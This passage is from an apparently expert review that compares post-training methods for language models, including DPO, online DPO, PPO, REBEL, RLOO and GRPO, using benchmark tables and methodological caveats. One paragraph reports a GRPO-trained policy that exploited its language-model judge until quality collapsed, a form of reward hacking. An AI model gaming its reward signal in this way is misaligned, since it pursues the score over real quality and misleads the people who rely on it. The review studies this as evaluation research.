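| Iterated DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | – |
| REINFORCE | – | – | 70.7 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | – | – | 74.2 |
| RLOO, 4 samples | – | – | 77.9 |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

For the largest model, Gao and colleagues copied the REINFORCE and RLOO figures from Ahmadian and colleagues and the PPO figure from Huang and colleagues. The top three methods are within half a point of one another, and REBEL's score has a standard deviation of 1.74 points across runs, so the three are effectively tied. Huang and colleagues' PPO run also suggests that the weakness Ahmadian and colleagues found in PPO depends on the implementation.

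The two smaller model sizes give a cleaner test of the loss. For iterated DPO, Gao and colleagues kept REBEL's procedure and changed only the loss. DPO's loss used only which of two new summaries had the higher reward, while REBEL's also used the size of the difference. REBEL scored 7.9 and 7.1 points higher. It also moved slightly further from the SFT model, with a KL divergence of 29.0 compared with 28.1 at 2.8B, but that difference is too small to explain much of the gap.

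The same experiment shows that reward scores can be misleading. At 2.8B, offline DPO had a slightly higher reward score than iterated DPO (2.40 compared with 2.37), but its win rate was more than nine points lower. Its KL divergence from the SFT model was 64.3, more than twice that of iterated DPO.

REBEL's advantage was smaller in a test on general chat. Gao and colleagues sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and kept the ones that a reward model ranked best and worst. They then ran one round of DPO and one round of REBEL on the same pairs. REBEL scored 48.3 on length-controlled AlpacaEval and DPO scored 44.9, but the two methods were nearly equal on raw AlpacaEval win rate (41.8 and 41.6) and Arena-Hard (34.5 and 34.0). Two more rounds of REBEL raised its length-controlled score to 49.7 but lowered its Arena-Hard score to 30.0.

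Such scores are not comparable between papers. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) trained the same Llama model as Gao and colleagues with DPO on very similar data, but obtained a raw AlpacaEval win rate of 24.60, compared with their 41.6. The paper's own method beats its DPO baseline by 0.55 points, about a thirtieth of the 17-point difference between the two DPO results.

### Online DPO, GRPO and RLOO since 2025

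In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they updated DPO's sampling policy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for up to 1,500 steps on 1,000 prompts from real conversations, with the 8-billion-parameter Athene reward model. In the offline version, the starting model generated every response. The semi-online versions updated the sampling policy every five or ten steps, and the online version did so at every step. For each prompt, DPO trained on the responses with the highest and lowest rewards.

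| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. Both versions used the same model, prompts, reward model and loss, and both learned from the model's own responses, so the gap must come from how recently the sampling policy had been updated. Updating that policy every five or ten steps kept most of the benefit, but training on these prompts became unstable when it was updated only every 100 steps.

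Online DPO led GRPO by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval but trailed it by 3.9 on Arena-Hard. This version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation or response length, and it always trains on fresh samples. The experiment therefore compares online DPO with RLOO, except for how the KL penalty is handled.

The size of the gains depends on the judge. In the table's AlpacaEval column, where the judge is a 2023 version of GPT-4, online DPO gained 56 points over the starting model. It gained less with GPT-4o as judge, but Lanchantin and colleagues report inconsistent scores. Their main results table gives a rise of 39 points, from 21.3 to 60.1, and a later table gives a rise of 31 points, from 32.0 to 62.8.

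Training only on chat prompts also reduced mathematical accuracy, which preference benchmarks do not measure. With online DPO, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on a mix of chat prompts and mathematics problems instead raised accuracy to 57.3% and gave a slightly higher AlpacaEval score than chat alone. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on mathematics, online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO all scored between 57% and 59%, compared with 53.7% for offline DPO.

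Spangher and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to tune competing methods equally. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 17 algorithms, giving each the same search over three settings with three values each. They then used a larger reward model to compare the trained models' answers with the SFT model's on 200 prompts. They ran DPO online, and their REINFORCE with a baseline is closely related to RLOO.

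| Method | Reddit summaries | Assistant dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

With 200 prompts, the standard error is about three points, which is too large to rank the top three methods. PPO's deficit of about ten points on both tasks is harder to attribute to chance. However, the search covered PPO's learning rate, KL coefficient and sampling temperature but not its batch size, which had a large effect in Xu and colleagues' programming tests.

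The judge is also only 70% accurate, according to Spangher and colleagues. If its mistakes were random, even a policy that was better on every prompt would win only 70% of comparisons on average. GRPO's 75% win rate could be luck, or the judge's mistakes may favour GRPO's style.

Correcting for style can remove an apparent gain. *AERO* evaluated Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training with either online DPO or the paper's own method, which decides when to consult a more reliable judge. After Arena-Hard's correction for length and formatting, online DPO scored 17.7, with a confidence interval from 16.5 to 19.0. Neither method's score was clearly different from that of the original model, which ranked above two other trained versions.

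Direct comparisons of RLOO and GRPO mostly find small differences. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), where models learn to locate items on a screen, RLOO averaged 65.7% and GRPO 65.3%. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* advises readers to expect a modest difference at reasonable group sizes.

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found a clear advantage for RLOO over GRPO in an agent trained on AI feedback. But the RLOO runs used fresh samples, while the GRPO runs used samples from an outdated policy. Dr. GRPO, which drops GRPO's normalisation, brought no clear gain, so the freshness of the samples may explain more of the difference than normalisation does.

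*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares methods on school mathematics using one codebase. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 58.0% of problems after training with a version of GRPO, 54.4% with SFT, 49.1% with DPO and 38.7% with SimPO. At 7 billion parameters, where GRPO was not tested, SimPO scored highest (85.8%) and SFT lowest (76.4%). This reversal is partly due to whether the models wrote their answers in the required format.

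Li also trained 19 variants of DPO at the smaller size, with five runs each. None was significantly better than DPO under a strict test that corrected for the 19 comparisons. ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but the difference was not significant. The result therefore rules out large, reliable gains from changing the loss, but not gains of a few points.

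Developers now put much of their effort into the reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes GRPO training with a language model as the judge. Asking the judge to choose between two answers worked better than asking it to score each one, because the scores within a group were too close together. The developers subtracted a length penalty from the reward because the judge preferred long answers. In their first recipe, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge. Their internal evaluation predicted that the final model would beat GLM 5.2 in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%.

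### Equal data, tuning and compute

The table lists the main comparisons. The third column gives the source of the prompts or pairs, and the fourth gives the reward used in training.

| Study | Model | Data | Reward | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Ten models, 0.5B to 32B | OffsetBias | OffsetBiasRM for VAR, pair labels for DPO | Score from OffsetBiasRM | VAR above DPO in 19 of 20 settings |
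| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | HH-RLHF | Learned from human choices | Score from a separate reward model | PPO, then iterated DPO, then DPO |
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B | Five preference datasets | Learned from the same pairs | Mean of 11 benchmarks | PPO 0.7 above DPO |
| Gao and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | Reddit summaries | Learned, same size as the policy | GPT-4 win rate | REBEL 2.8 above PPO and 7.1 above iterated DPO |
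| Gao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback prompts, own responses | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard | REBEL 3.4 and 0.5 above DPO |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B | Reddit summaries and HH dialogue | 2B reward model | Win rate from a 7B reward model | GRPO and online DPO about 10 or more above PPO |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Real user prompts, own responses | Athene | AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard | Online DPO 30 and 12 above offline DPO |

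None of these studies controls for data, tuning and compute at once. The best-supported finding is that online training outperforms offline DPO. Xu et al., Gao et al. and Lanchantin et al. all found this, and Lanchantin et al. kept the loss and number of steps the same. Online training takes more computation, but the semi-online runs suggest a way to make it more efficient, because machines can generate responses for several steps in parallel.

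The evidence that any one online loss is best is much weaker. Online DPO and RLOO-style training rank in opposite orders on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and they scored nearly the same when Spangher and colleagues searched equally over both methods. REBEL's lead over iterated DPO on summarization is the strongest sign that using the size of the reward difference helps, but that result comes from the group that designed REBEL. At 2.8B parameters, REBEL used less time and memory than PPO or four-sample RLOO.

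PPO's ranking depends mostly on how it is implemented. Xu and Gao and their colleagues found that it beats iterated DPO, but Spangher and colleagues found that it loses to online DPO by about ten points. With equal preference data, PPO beats offline DPO by less than one point on average and needs far more computation.

VAR's lead over DPO has not yet been tested with learning rates tuned separately for each method. VAR's comparison with GRPO on Qwen is more informative, because GRPO did at least as well as DPO in that run. GRPO scored one point higher than VAR but took four times as long to train per epoch. With the same compute as VAR, which scored 67.25, GRPO would have completed about a quarter of an epoch, and Du and colleagues do not report its score at that point.
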